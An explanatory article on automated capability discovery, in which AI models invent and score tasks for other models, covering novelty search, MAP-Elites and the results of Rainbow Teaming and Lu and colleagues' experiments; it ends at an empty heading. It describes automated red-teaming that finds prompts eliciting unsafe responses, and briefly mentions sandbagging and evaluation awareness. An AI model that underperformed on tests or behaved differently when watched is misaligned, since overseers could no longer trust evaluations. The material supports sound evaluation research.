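# Automated open-ended capability discovery: using AI models to probe other models

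## What automated capability discovery is

Automated capability discovery is a way of testing AI models in which one model invents tasks, gives them to another model (or to a copy of itself) and scores the answers. It is meant to find abilities and failures that nobody had thought to test for. The name comes from a system that Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) described in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, but other methods use the same idea, some of them called automated auditing or automated red teaming. The model that invents the tasks is the probing model; papers also call it a scientist, auditor or investigator. The model under test is the target model, or subject.

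Such methods are needed because general-purpose models have such varied abilities. Testers of a chess program know what to test because the program does only one thing. A general-purpose model can draft legal letters, repair computer code and plan holidays, and nobody chose most of these abilities individually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) notes that the field has no complete, up-to-date account of what AI systems can do and no agreed way to classify their abilities. Developers also deploy these models in settings with too many possible situations to foresee and test them all.

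Researchers usually measure what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring. Benchmarks are good for comparing models because every model gets the same questions. They become less useful over time, because models may see the questions during training and because the scores no longer separate models once several are near the maximum. Even a new benchmark covers only what its author thought to include. Lu and colleagues call the rest the "unknown unknowns" and point out that people often find them by playing with a new model, as when someone asks a chatbot to count the letter r in "strawberry". Someone writing a graduate-level science exam has no reason to include that question. In automated discovery, a model does this exploration and can continue for thousands of rounds.

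### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do when it tries and has a good prompt, while a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction. For example, splitting a restaurant bill six ways, tip included, is a capability, while giving in to a diner who insists on the wrong total is a propensity. A model may have both, and a test of its arithmetic would not reveal the propensity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about dangerous abilities, that showing a system can complete a task gives little evidence of when it will attempt it.

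*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It also distinguishes competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). Testers see only performance, so they have to infer competence. Repeated success is decent evidence of it, but failure may mean only that the prompt was poor or that the model lacked a tool such as a calculator.

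Elicitation means closing that gap with better prompts, tools, more computing time per answer or extra training. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers who sign it to elicit a model's capabilities well enough to limit two risks. One is that they underestimate the model because they made too little effort, and the other is sandbagging, in which the model performs below its ability during a test.

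Capabilities and propensities also need different scoring. More of a capability is rarely a handicap. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, accordingly models the chance of success on a task as a curve that only rises with ability:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the steepness of the curve, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With many propensities, both too much and too little do harm. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

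$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper edges of the acceptable band, and $A$ rescales the curve so that it peaks at 1. A further adjustment to $a$ keeps the curve well behaved when the band is narrow. Their example is a choice between ten dollars for certain, a 50% chance of thirty, and a 1% chance of five hundred, with average payoffs of ten, fifteen and five dollars. A model that is too risk-averse takes the certain ten dollars and one that is too risk-seeking takes the chance of five hundred, so both miss the best option, which is the 50% chance of thirty. If too much of a tendency never hurts, $b_u$ goes to infinity and the formula reduces to the capability curve.

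In automated discovery, a capability task needs a correct answer, while a propensity task needs someone to have decided how much of the tendency is right. The discovery loop cannot make that decision by itself.

### The loop, with one task followed through it

The generic loop has five steps: propose, filter for novelty, run, score, and store. It centers on a growing archive of the tasks found so far, which a person starts with a few trivial entries. One of Lu and colleagues' seed tasks is to repeat a greeting such as "Hello, world!" exactly.

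In the propose step, the probing model sees a small sample of the archive and an instruction to come up with something new and interesting. Suppose that it writes a task family about night trains. A task family is a group of related tasks with shared instructions and one scoring rule, usually in the form of a short program. The instructions here are to give the arrival time on the station clock, and the family has three instances:

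- A train leaves at 09:10 and takes 2 hours 20 minutes.
- A train leaves at 22:50 on a Tuesday in June and takes 3 hours 35 minutes.
- A train leaves at 22:50 on the night before the last Sunday in March, when the clocks go forward, and again takes 3 hours 35 minutes.

The program holds the answers 11:30, 02:25 and 03:25.

Next comes a novelty filter, without which the loop could keep producing sums indefinitely. Software converts the description of the new family into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and fetches the nearest entries in the archive, for example "add two numbers" and "convert minutes into hours". The probing model then decides whether the new family really differs from them. The night train family passes because it involves midnight and the clock change, but a family about night buses proposed one round later would be rejected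 as too similar to it.

The target model then attempts each instance several times, since its answers can vary between attempts. The prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step, which is a light form of elicitation.

Scoring the train task is easy because the program only has to compare two clock times. A polite letter of complaint to the railway can't be scored this way, so for that task the loop would use a judge model, which reads the response and decides whether it succeeds or how strongly it shows some behaviour. The probing model may also serve as the judge. A judge can be useful because recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one, although judges also make errors.

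Finally, the loop stores the family with its results, including both successes and failures. Suppose the target model got the first two trains right every time and the clock-change train wrong every time. This may be a failure mode, a recurring pattern of error, but one instance is weak evidence of a pattern. The archive guides later rounds without anyone setting a goal in advance. For example, the probing model may see the night trains in its sample and move on to flights across the date line.

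### Three uses, and what a person supplies in each

In free exploration, a person supplies the seed tasks, a general instruction to look for anything new and interesting, a rule for rejecting near-duplicates and a budget, without naming an ability or fault to look for. The search produces a varied collection of tasks with the target model's results on each. The person also shapes the search by choosing the probing model, because that model's judgments of what is interesting determine the direction of the search.

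People also use the loop to generate tests for a behaviour they name in advance. They supply a description of the behaviour, or opening instructions for scenarios in which it might appear. With Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, researchers write these instructions in ordinary language. A probing model then carries out whole conversations with the target model, with simulated users and tools, and a judge model scores each transcript on several scales so that researchers can find the ones worth reading. The method can discover the circumstances that bring out the behaviour, such as the kind of user, the tools and the amount of pressure, but not the behaviour itself, since someone had to think of it first. Novelty in this use means variety among scenarios, which a tool may get from the list of instructions without keeping an archive.

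Searching for one model's weaknesses requires different instructions. A person supplies an area to search, a definition of failure and a budget, and the loop chooses each new task based on the target model's earlier results. After the failure on the March train, the loop would try the October clock change, then leap days, then time zones, until it had found the limits of the weakness. Human red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, adapt in the same way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as their main advantage over benchmarks. However, a set of tasks chosen because one model failed them is not a fair test for comparing that model with another.

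Real systems mix these uses. For example, a probing model that is exploring freely may still make its tasks harder when the target model solves them too easily.

### Exploration and tests from a threat model

Many developers begin safety testing with a threat model, a structured account of how harm could occur and what the AI model would contribute to it. The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for this, called risk modelling. Developers identify the large-scale risks their model could pose, write scenarios for each, and use those scenarios to guide their evaluation of the model. The list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

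A cyber offence scenario, for example, might have a small criminal group breaking into a hospital's network. The test author works out which steps the group could not manage unaided and builds tasks around them. The developer can then say before the test what score would count as dangerous and what would follow from it. The scenario also determines how hard testers should try at elicitation, because the Code requires them to at least match what the relevant misusers could get out of the model. Free exploration has no such scenario, so a surprising success at an invented puzzle comes with no account of who could do what with it.

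A threat model can miss harms that nobody wrote down, and it can be wrong about how a listed harm would come about. More testing within the same categories does not help with this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' safety policies, rightly criticizes one policy for red teaming that looks for speculative faults only within predetermined kinds of output, and contrasts this with a search that could uncover a new domain of risk.

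Exploration may also miss abilities that appear only after days of work, with specialised tools, or under prompts that take an expert to write. A probing model can also spend a thousand rounds on unimportant word puzzles. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that red teaming that finds nothing proves little, and this applies at least as strongly to automated exploration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes the set of behaviours and capabilities that matter in a given context from the set that testers have adequately characterised. Exploration can enlarge the second set, but nobody can compute what is still missing because nobody has a list of the first.

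These gaps differ enough that doing both makes sense. The Code of Practice requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours alongside the scenario work, and Lu and colleagues advise using their method to supplement existing tests rather than replace them.

A discovered task suggests an ability or failure to investigate, but does not yet measure it. In the March train example, the instance gave a date but no country. In the United States the clocks have already gone forward by the last Sunday in March, so 02:25 is correct for an American train, and the target model's "failure" is a fault in the task. This is a false discovery, meaning a reported ability or failure that really comes from a bad task, a wrong score or chance.

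Chance alone can produce many striking results. If a model succeeds half the time at every task, and a loop runs each of 1,000 tasks five times, the model has a 1 in 32 chance of failing any given task all five times. About 31 tasks would then look like consistent failures, and about as many would look like consistent successes. A search that keeps striking cases will keep these too. The share of archived tasks that a model solves also doesn't estimate how often it succeeds in ordinary use, because the loop chose the tasks for their novelty and not for how often people need them.

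Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further problem for propensity findings. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with a real user, or just differently. A single transcript can show that a behaviour occurs under test conditions, but not how often it would occur outside them.

To turn the train result into a measurement, someone would have to specify the country, check the answer key, write new instances without using the loop to select them, and run them many times under several prompts. Anthropic similarly treats a Petri transcript that shows worrying behaviour as informative in itself and as a reason to investigate further.

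## The search algorithms it borrows: novelty search and quality-diversity

The archive and the novelty filter in the discovery loop come from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to candidate designs, tests the results and builds on the ones it keeps. Most of these programs look for a single best design. From about 2008, some researchers wrote programs that collect many different designs, because they had found that searching directly for a goal often fails to reach it.

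### Searching without an objective

An evolutionary program normally scores each candidate by its closeness to the goal and breeds the next generation from the top scorers. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this goes wrong whenever the route to the goal first leads away from it. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together to escape. A search that rewarded pulling would discard any candidate that pushed. They call such problems deceptive, and call the unpromising designs along the route stepping stones.

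Their alternative, novelty search, leaves the goal out of the scoring. A candidate earns credit for behaving differently from earlier candidates, and its novelty is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of $x$ among the current candidates and an archive of past candidates that were novel when they appeared. The user chooses how to describe a behaviour and how to measure distance.

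Suppose robots explore a long corridor, $k$ is 2, and earlier robots stopped 1, 2, 3 and 9 metres from the entrance. A new robot that stops at 4 metres is 1 and 2 metres from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5. One that stops at 15 metres is 6 and 12 metres from its own, so it scores 9. The search favours the second robot even if the goal is at 5 metres. Once that robot is in the archive, the next one to stop at 15 metres scores only 3, the average of 0 and 6.

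Lehman and Stanley tested the idea in a hard simulated maze with dead ends close to the goal. Scoring robots by their final distance from the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while random selection solved it in 4. Novelty search, which described each robot only by where it ended up, solved it in 39. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the experiment with values of $k$ from 5 to 30 and found that the original value of 15 worked best on the original mazes, while 10 did better on the hardest new one.

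Novelty search can struggle when there are many easy ways to produce something new but useless. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the maze, robots could end somewhere new just by wandering through the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and the goal-based search solved it in 2. Test questions for language models are more like the open maze than the closed one, since anyone can make endless new sums by changing the numbers.

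Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into 16 squares and counted robots that ended in the same square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still worked. When they described each robot by its distance from the goal, the success rate fell to 11 of 40, because this measure can treat robots on opposite sides of the maze as the same, which hid the stepping stones.

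### MAP-Elites, step by step

Novelty search rewards a new behaviour whether or not it is any good. Quality-diversity search instead collects solutions that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. The user chooses a measure of performance and a few features, then divides each feature into ranges, which produces a grid. The algorithm looks for the best solution in every cell:

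1. Generate some random solutions, measure the features and performance of each, and put it in the matching cell. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a copy of its occupant with a random change, called a mutation.
3. Measure the features and performance of the copy.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, store it there. Otherwise store it only if it outperforms the occupant, which it then replaces.
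5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

For example, a designer might sort robots by height and weight and score them by speed in kilometres per hour. Suppose the search starts from three random designs. Two are short and light, with speeds of 4 and 2, so only the faster one stays. The third is heavy and of medium height, with a speed of 3. Five updates follow:

- The short, light robot gets longer legs. It is now of medium height, still light, and slower, at 2. Its cell is empty, so it stays.
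- The heavy robot gets a thinner frame, which makes it medium in both height and weight, with a speed of 5. This cell is empty too.
- The slow robot from the first update gets still longer legs. It becomes tall and light and reaches 7, in another empty cell.
- The tall robot gets shorter legs and lands in the cell for light robots of medium height, with a speed of 6. It replaces the occupant, whose speed is 2.
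- The robot of medium height and weight gets a bigger battery, which makes it heavy and cuts its speed to 2. The occupant of that cell does 3, so the algorithm discards the newcomer.

| Height | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | empty | empty |
| Medium | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Tall | 7 | empty | empty |

The fastest robot descends from one with a speed of only 2. A search for speed alone would probably have discarded that ancestor, but this search kept it because no other robot was in its cell.

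Four cells are still empty. Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons: no design with those features exists, or the search failed to find one. Similarly, if a tester uses such a grid to collect a model's failures and a cell holds no serious failure, the tester can't tell whether the model has none of that kind or the search missed it.

In Mouret and Clune's experiments with small neural networks, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than three other methods given the same number of evaluations, and it also found better individual solutions. Most solutions in the grid had parents in nearby cells, but their longer lineages often passed through many regions, which supports the idea of stepping stones. Mouret and Clune published these results as a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies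 Correlation*, acknowledge that the method needs many evaluations. When evaluating a language model, each one requires at least one call to the target model and usually another to a judge.

### Language models write the mutations and judge the novelty

Random changes work well on a list of a robot's dimensions, but they mostly turn a sentence into nonsense. A language model can give an exam question a new subject or an extra step, and the result is still an exam question. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes such models as general mutation operators because they can produce variations on almost any example.

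Researchers also began using models for the harder job of deciding which differences are worthwhile. People can recognise an interesting task but struggle to define what makes it interesting, let alone measure it. *OMNI* (2023) therefore uses the judgement of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on a great deal of human writing, instead of a formula.

In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) built this into a system that invents training tasks for a simulated robot. Their example is kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions, which yields countless tasks that a robot could learn but nobody would care about. Earlier systems in which language models wrote the mutations often kept a fixed archive with features a person had chosen. The archive in OMNI-EPIC has no grid and can grow indefinitely.

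Each round begins with a random task from the archive and the tasks most similar to it. A language model reads these and describes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard for the robot. Faldor and colleagues show it similar tasks, rather than very different ones, so that it can use them as stepping stones. A model then writes the task as a program, including the simulated world, the reward and the condition for stopping. If the program fails to compile, the model gets the error message and up to five tries to fix it.

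A novelty filter like the one in the discovery loop then checks whether the finished task is "interestingly new", because the proposing model is shown only a small part of the archive and could easily repeat an earlier task. If the task passes, the robot trains on it, and the archive records failures as well as successes.

Automated Capability Discovery uses a similar loop, but it tests a language model instead of training a robot. Clune co-wrote the papers on MAP-Elites, OMNI-EPIC and Automated Capability Discovery.

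### Novel and learnable, but to whom?

Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things without a fixed goal. Hughes and colleagues made this more exact by bringing in an observer, who watches the system's products arrive one after another and tries to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if

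$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict. An open-ended system has both properties.

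A television showing random static fails the test because the observer soon learns what static looks like on average, and after that nothing on the screen is novel. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, unrelated kind of static, the novelty returns, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one, so nothing is learnable.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs new but incomprehensible, an engineering student would find them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight would find nothing new in them. What counts as interesting also depends on the observer, because the choice of error measure determines which features of a product are worth predicting.

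In a discovery loop, the observer is usually the probing model. Real loops prompt this model to judge whether a task is new instead of calculating a prediction error, but the definition still helps show what can go wrong. The probing model may rate an ability as ordinary and pass over it, even though it would astonish the testers. It may also mistake the target model's errors for noise if they follow a pattern it can't recognize. And if it sees only a few archive entries, it can mistake an old task for a new one.

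Hughes and colleagues expect that a superhuman system with a larger memory than ours might still judge itself open-ended long after people could no longer follow it. They conclude that, for safety, the human observer has to take priority. In capability discovery, then, counting the tasks that the probing model found novel doesn't measure how many would be new to the people responsible for the target model.

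### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used MAP-Elites in *Rainbow Teaming* to find prompts that make a language model respond badly. They mostly looked for unsafe responses, but they also applied the method to question answering, where a successful prompt can be a harmless question that the target model gets wrong. Suppose a grid for such questions has ten subjects along one axis and ten ranges of question length along the other. It then has 100 cells, each with room for one question.

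Each round starts with a randomly chosen existing question and a randomly chosen destination cell. For example, the question might be a short one about history, and the cell might be for long questions about geography. A probing model, which Samvelyan and colleagues call the mutator, rewrites the question once for each feature, in this case first to change the subject and then the length. Software rejects the new question if its wording is too close to the original's. Otherwise, the target model answers it, and a judge model compares this answer with the target model's answer to the question already in the cell. The cell then holds whichever question led to the worse answer.

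The original MAP-Elites determines which cell a new solution belongs to only after making it. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell first, so they don't need a classifier to sort the prompts, and the mutator can't miss whole categories. They can also target cells with weak prompts more often.

The judge compares pairs of responses because models agree with people more often on comparisons than on scores for single answers. Scores also have a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, the search can no longer detect a better one. The judge votes several times on each pair, including with the order reversed, since models can favour a response because of its position. For question answering, the judge also has to know the right answers. For example, if it has the same wrong figure for the length of a river as the target model, it will miss the question that exposes the error.

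The reported results come from the safety version, which used a grid of ten risk categories by ten styles of prompt. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew an unsafe response from two Llama models, and 98% did so from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 judged which responses were unsafe. In a check on 100 cases, it agreed with people 81% of the time, while people agreed with each other 83% of the time. The tested models are small and now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

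Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler searches. One ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch, and the other only mutated prompts within their own cells. Both did worse than the full method. A prompt that worked in one category was often a useful starting point for another, as the slow robot was in the 3 by 3 grid.

### What the grid leaves out

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used the same kind of search on a program that plays football in a video game. The grid divided the pitch into 160 areas by ball position, and the search looked for situations in each area where the program did much worse than a reference player. A pitch suits this method because every situation falls into one of the areas. Nobody has a comparable map of all the questions one could ask a language model, so whoever sets up the grid has to choose its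 axes, and the search looks for variety only along those.

On a grid of subjects and lengths, the night train question from the previous section, which involves a clock change, shares a cell with every other travel question of similar length. If a question about a long chain of connections makes the target model fail more often, it replaces the night train question. The archive then loses a separate failure mode, and the loss isn't visible in the grid.

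In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) reduced this loss by letting a cell hold many prompts. Comparing each new prompt with every prompt already in the cell would take too long, so their judge scores each response separately by the probability that it is unsafe, and the archive keeps every prompt whose response scores above a threshold. On one target model, this produced 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 from their run of the original method. This scoring brings back the fixed scale that Samvelyan and colleagues had avoided, and the axes are still risk category and prompt style.

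Dang and colleagues report that diversity stayed about the same, but they measured only the best prompt in each cell of the archive, because measuring the whole archive would have taken too much computation. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the ten thousand prompts differ much from one another. Their measure also counts only shared words, so two prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words would look diverse.

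Prompts can also be grouped by their similarity to each other instead of by a grid. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) sorted prompts into "species" by how similar their texts were, then chose parents for new prompts from those species. They compared two ways of measuring similarity, using embeddings or asking a language model whether each text implied the other. They combined each measure with two grouping rules. One rule let a prompt join a species if it was close to the species' leader, and the other if it was close to enough members in a chain of neighbours.

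On a collection of 3,139 prompts, embeddings with the chain rule gave 167 species, with 1.7% of the grouped prompts off topic. The implication measure with the chain rule gave 10 species, one of which held 96% of the grouped prompts, and about 81% were off topic. The chain rule can put two unrelated prompts in one species if a series of intermediate prompts connects them.

Shelar and Desell ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. The chain rule scored higher on average at finding prompts that drew harmful responses, but the runs varied too much to establish an advantage. The best prompts grew more alike over time in every version of the search. One of the two top-scoring versions typically ended with just two species, so the number of species did not reliably indicate how well the search had worked.

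Without the grid, the similarity measure and the grouping rule determine what counts as different. In OMNI-EPIC, this depends largely on a language model's judgment of what is interesting, which comes from its training and is harder to inspect than a grid. Anyone can read a grid's axes and notice that clock changes are missing, but if the model's judgment leaves out some kind of failure, the archive has no empty cell to reveal the gap.

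## Experiments in which a model explores another model freely

Automated Capability Discovery also uses no grid and relies on language models to judge what is new. Lu and colleagues ran the method for 5,000 rounds on each of three pairs of models. Their first account of the work, *Beyond Benchmarking* (2024), explored whether models could be evaluated without any human involvement. By 2025 they recommended the method only as a supplement to other tests.

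### What the probing model writes

The probing model writes each task family as a Python class, a bundle of related functions. Lu and colleagues took the format, in simplified form, from a standard published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The class has three functions: one lists the tasks, one produces the instructions and one scores the answer. The night train family would look like this:

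```python
class TaskFamily:
    @staticmethod
    def get_tasks():
        return {
            "1": {"night": "a Tuesday in June", "answer": "02:25"},
            "2": {"night": "the night the clocks go forward", "answer": "03:25"},
        }

    @staticmethod
    def get_instructions(t):
        return (f"On {t['night']}, a train leaves Hamburg at 22:50 and reaches "
                "another German city 3 hours 35 minutes later. Give the arrival "
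                "time on the station clock as HH:MM.")

    @staticmethod
    def score(t, submission):
        return 1.0 if submission.strip() == t["answer"] else 0.0
```

Each family must contain exactly two tasks, so this example leaves out the easy daytime train used earlier. The score is 1 or 0, and a crash in the scoring code counts as 0. An answer of "2:25" would also score 0 here, because the program compares the text character by character.

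For tasks that code can't score, such as writing short stories, the scoring function asks GPT-4o to judge the response, giving it the instructions, the response and any extra criteria, such as a minimum length. Lu and colleagues tell the probing model to use this judge unless code would score the task better.

The probing model also names the capability the family is supposed to measure and estimates how hard the family would be for a person, on a scale from 1 to 5. Before writing any of this, it reasons briefly about what to propose and may predict whether the target model will succeed.

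### How a family gets into the archive

In each round after the trivial seed tasks, the probing model receives the full code of one earlier task family that the target model solved, along with short summaries of other families. It also receives a warning that the target model may have failed an earlier task either because it lacked the ability or because the task was faulty.

New task families therefore branch off from successes. If the target model handles daytime trains, the probing model may try night trains next, but a family that the target model failed appears only as a summary. The search thus differs from a hunt for weaknesses, which may be one reason the archives contain many more successes than failures.

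The system runs the first draft of a task family on the target model and shows the results to the probing model, which usually revises the family, in up to five rounds of reflection. The probing model checks for coding errors, ambiguous instructions, answers given away in the question and ways to score without doing the task. A family can enter the archive only if the probing model marks it as finished.

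Seeing the results helps the probing model find bugs in its tests. If the target model answered "2:25" and scored 0, the probing model could make the scoring more tolerant. But seeing the results also lets the target model's answers influence the wording of the test. A probing model that revised after every failure and stopped after the first success would make the target model look better than it is. Lu and colleagues tell the probing model that failure is acceptable as long as the task is valid, which should reduce this problem.

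In the novelty filter, GPT-4o compares the family with its five nearest neighbours in the archive. It may consider whether the target model succeeded. If the target model failed a family about the clock change, that family could get in even if the model had solved a very similar one already in the archive, because the difference in outcome is interesting. This helps show where an ability ends, but it also means that a lucky or unlucky set of attempts can affect which families enter the archive.

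### What three successes out of five mean

The target model attempts each task five times. Lu and colleagues count a success rate of 60% or more as a pass, which means at least three of the five attempts. If the attempts are independent and the model's true chance of success on each is $p$, its chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

For a true success rate of 30%, the three terms are 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, so the model passes about 16% of the time.

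| True success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

The rule works well for tasks that the target model almost always or almost never solves, but it mislabels many tasks in between. Out of 1,000 tasks with a true success rate of 30%, about 163 would pass, and the same number would fail if the true rate were 70%. A probing model that adjusts its tasks to the limit of the target model's ability will produce more of these borderline cases.

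The published list of settings does not include a rule for combining the two tasks in a family, and the choice matters a lot. If the model's true success rate were 30% on both tasks, the family would pass less than 3% of the time if both tasks had to pass, about 5% if the ten attempts were pooled and six had to succeed, and about 30% if either task were enough. The label "solved" on a family is therefore only a rough guide to how reliably the model can do the task.

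### Three pairs of models

Each run had 5,000 generations, each of which produced at most one new family. The success rates below are averages calculated from the rates Lu and colleagues give for groups of similar families.

| Probing model | Target model | Families kept | Share of generations | Groups | Families solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 27% | 25 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 28% | 27 | 75% |
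| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 57% | 46 | 90% |

When GPT-4o explored itself, it failed about 143 of the 1,330 families. Its success rates were lowest on multi-step advanced mathematics (55%), puzzles (70%) and spatial tasks (75%). Lu and colleagues highlighted one failure in which GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4. It answered 10 instead of 12 on this question, which is probably too simple to appear in a difficult mathematics exam.

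At the other extreme, GPT-4o solved every task family in the groups for legal drafting, emotional dialogue, recipes and metaphors. It may be better at writing than at calculation. But writing tasks usually need a judge, and the judge was also GPT-4o. A survey of human raters also found the automated scores slightly too generous. For both reasons, the perfect scores are less informative than the 55%.

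Lu and colleagues tested the Llama model in two ways. They first gave it the archive from GPT-4o's exploration of itself. GPT-4o could do almost everything the Llama model could do. The gap between the models was largest on multi-step reasoning tasks and smaller on imaginative writing. Reusing an archive like this gives both models the same questions and scoring, as a benchmark does.

The comparison probably favours GPT-4o, though, because the families in that archive grew out of GPT-4o's successes and its answers helped to refine them. A family that would have shown the Llama model at its best was less likely to be there, since nobody had explored that model yet.

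They then started a new exploration in which GPT-4o probed the Llama model. This time the search could respond to what the weaker model got right and wrong. The Llama model solved 28% of the families in the main puzzle group, 42% in mathematics and 46% in scheduling and reasoning about time. The last group, with 26 families, has no direct counterpart among the groups from GPT-4o's exploration of itself, so a tester who only reused the first archive might have missed this weakness.

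In another failure, the Llama model got stuck on a puzzle about five neighbours and repeated the same contradictory deductions until it ran out of space. Lu and colleagues call this a real discovery by GPT-4o because Meta released the Llama model (listed in their code as Llama 3.1 8B) in July 2024, after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff of October 2023. GPT-4o could not have read about this model, so the loop was new information about it, but people already knew that small models get into such loops. GPT-4o needed only to set a familiar kind of puzzle and record what happened.

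### A different probing model finds different tasks

When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the probing model, the archive of tasks for GPT-4o more than doubled in size. On a map of all the tasks by similarity, Sonnet's tasks covered much of the same area as GPT-4o's and extended into invented languages, biology and the mixing of the senses. Lu and colleagues conclude that testers should use several probing models together. The comparison supports this, since only the probing model changed between the two runs.

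It is less clear that Sonnet found twice as many abilities. Nine of its 46 groups, containing 633 families in total, have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music, stories and models of language. Lu and colleagues had told the probing model not to combine too many ideas in one task. Anyone can keep producing new tasks by pairing subjects that nobody has paired before, much as the robots in Lehman and Stanley's open maze could always find another empty place to stop.

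GPT-4o checked novelty in all three runs, so Sonnet's higher rate does not come from a more lenient filter. But GPT-4o might judge Sonnet's ideas novel more readily than its own, even when Sonnet has only changed the subject.

The tasks Sonnet wrote sound harder than those GPT-4o wrote, but GPT-4o solved about the same share of both. One of Sonnet's tasks is to invent a language, with a tense system based on quantum superposition, for a species that lives in dark water and perceives by echolocation. That task has no answer key, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks are extremely difficult to score definitively, so a 90% success rate on them is weak evidence of what GPT-4o can do. The tasks are more useful for suggesting areas that lack a proper test.

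### Do the discoveries run out?

When GPT-4o explored itself, 27% of all generations added a task family to the archive, and roughly 20% still did near the end. Lu and colleagues take the slow decline as a sign that the process is open-ended and would have kept finding new tasks.

The rate would also level off if the filter made mistakes. If the probing model had run out of ideas and proposed only repeats, but GPT-4o wrongly accepted 20% of them, the archive would keep growing at that rate indefinitely. GPT-4o compares each family with only five neighbours, so it could miss a match if the embedding put a similar task further away. Someone could tell the two explanations apart by sampling families from the last few hundred generations and searching the whole archive for earlier equivalents.

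The remaining generations are not all repeats, because a generation can also fail if the probing model never finishes a working task. The rate of discovery therefore depends on both the probing model's ability to think of new tasks and its skill at programming them.

Lu and colleagues repeated GPT-4o's exploration of itself from three random starting points, with 500 generations each, to see how much the results depend on chance. The three archives covered roughly the same areas, which they describe as a stable "capability signature" of the target model. But GPT-4o was also the probing model in every run, so the pattern may equally reflect what GPT-4o tends to ask. If it overlooks clock changes in one run, it may well overlook them in the others, so rerunning the same pair is a poor way to find what it missed. The run with Sonnet changed the contents of the archive far more than changing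 the starting point did.

### What a discovery costs

GPT-4o's exploration of itself cost about $450, or $0.09 per generation and $0.34 per family kept. The run with the Llama model cost slightly less because the target model was cheaper. The run with Sonnet cost about 50% more, or roughly $675, but it kept more families, so each cost only about $0.23.

A search can lower its price per family by adding more families to its archive, even if no one learns anything from them. A tester looking for failures could instead divide the $450 by the 143 families that GPT-4o failed, which gives a little over $3 per failed family. That is very cheap, but some of these failures will come from faulty tasks or bad luck, and the figure leaves out the cost of having a person check them, which soon becomes the larger expense.

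### Abilities that the design can't reach

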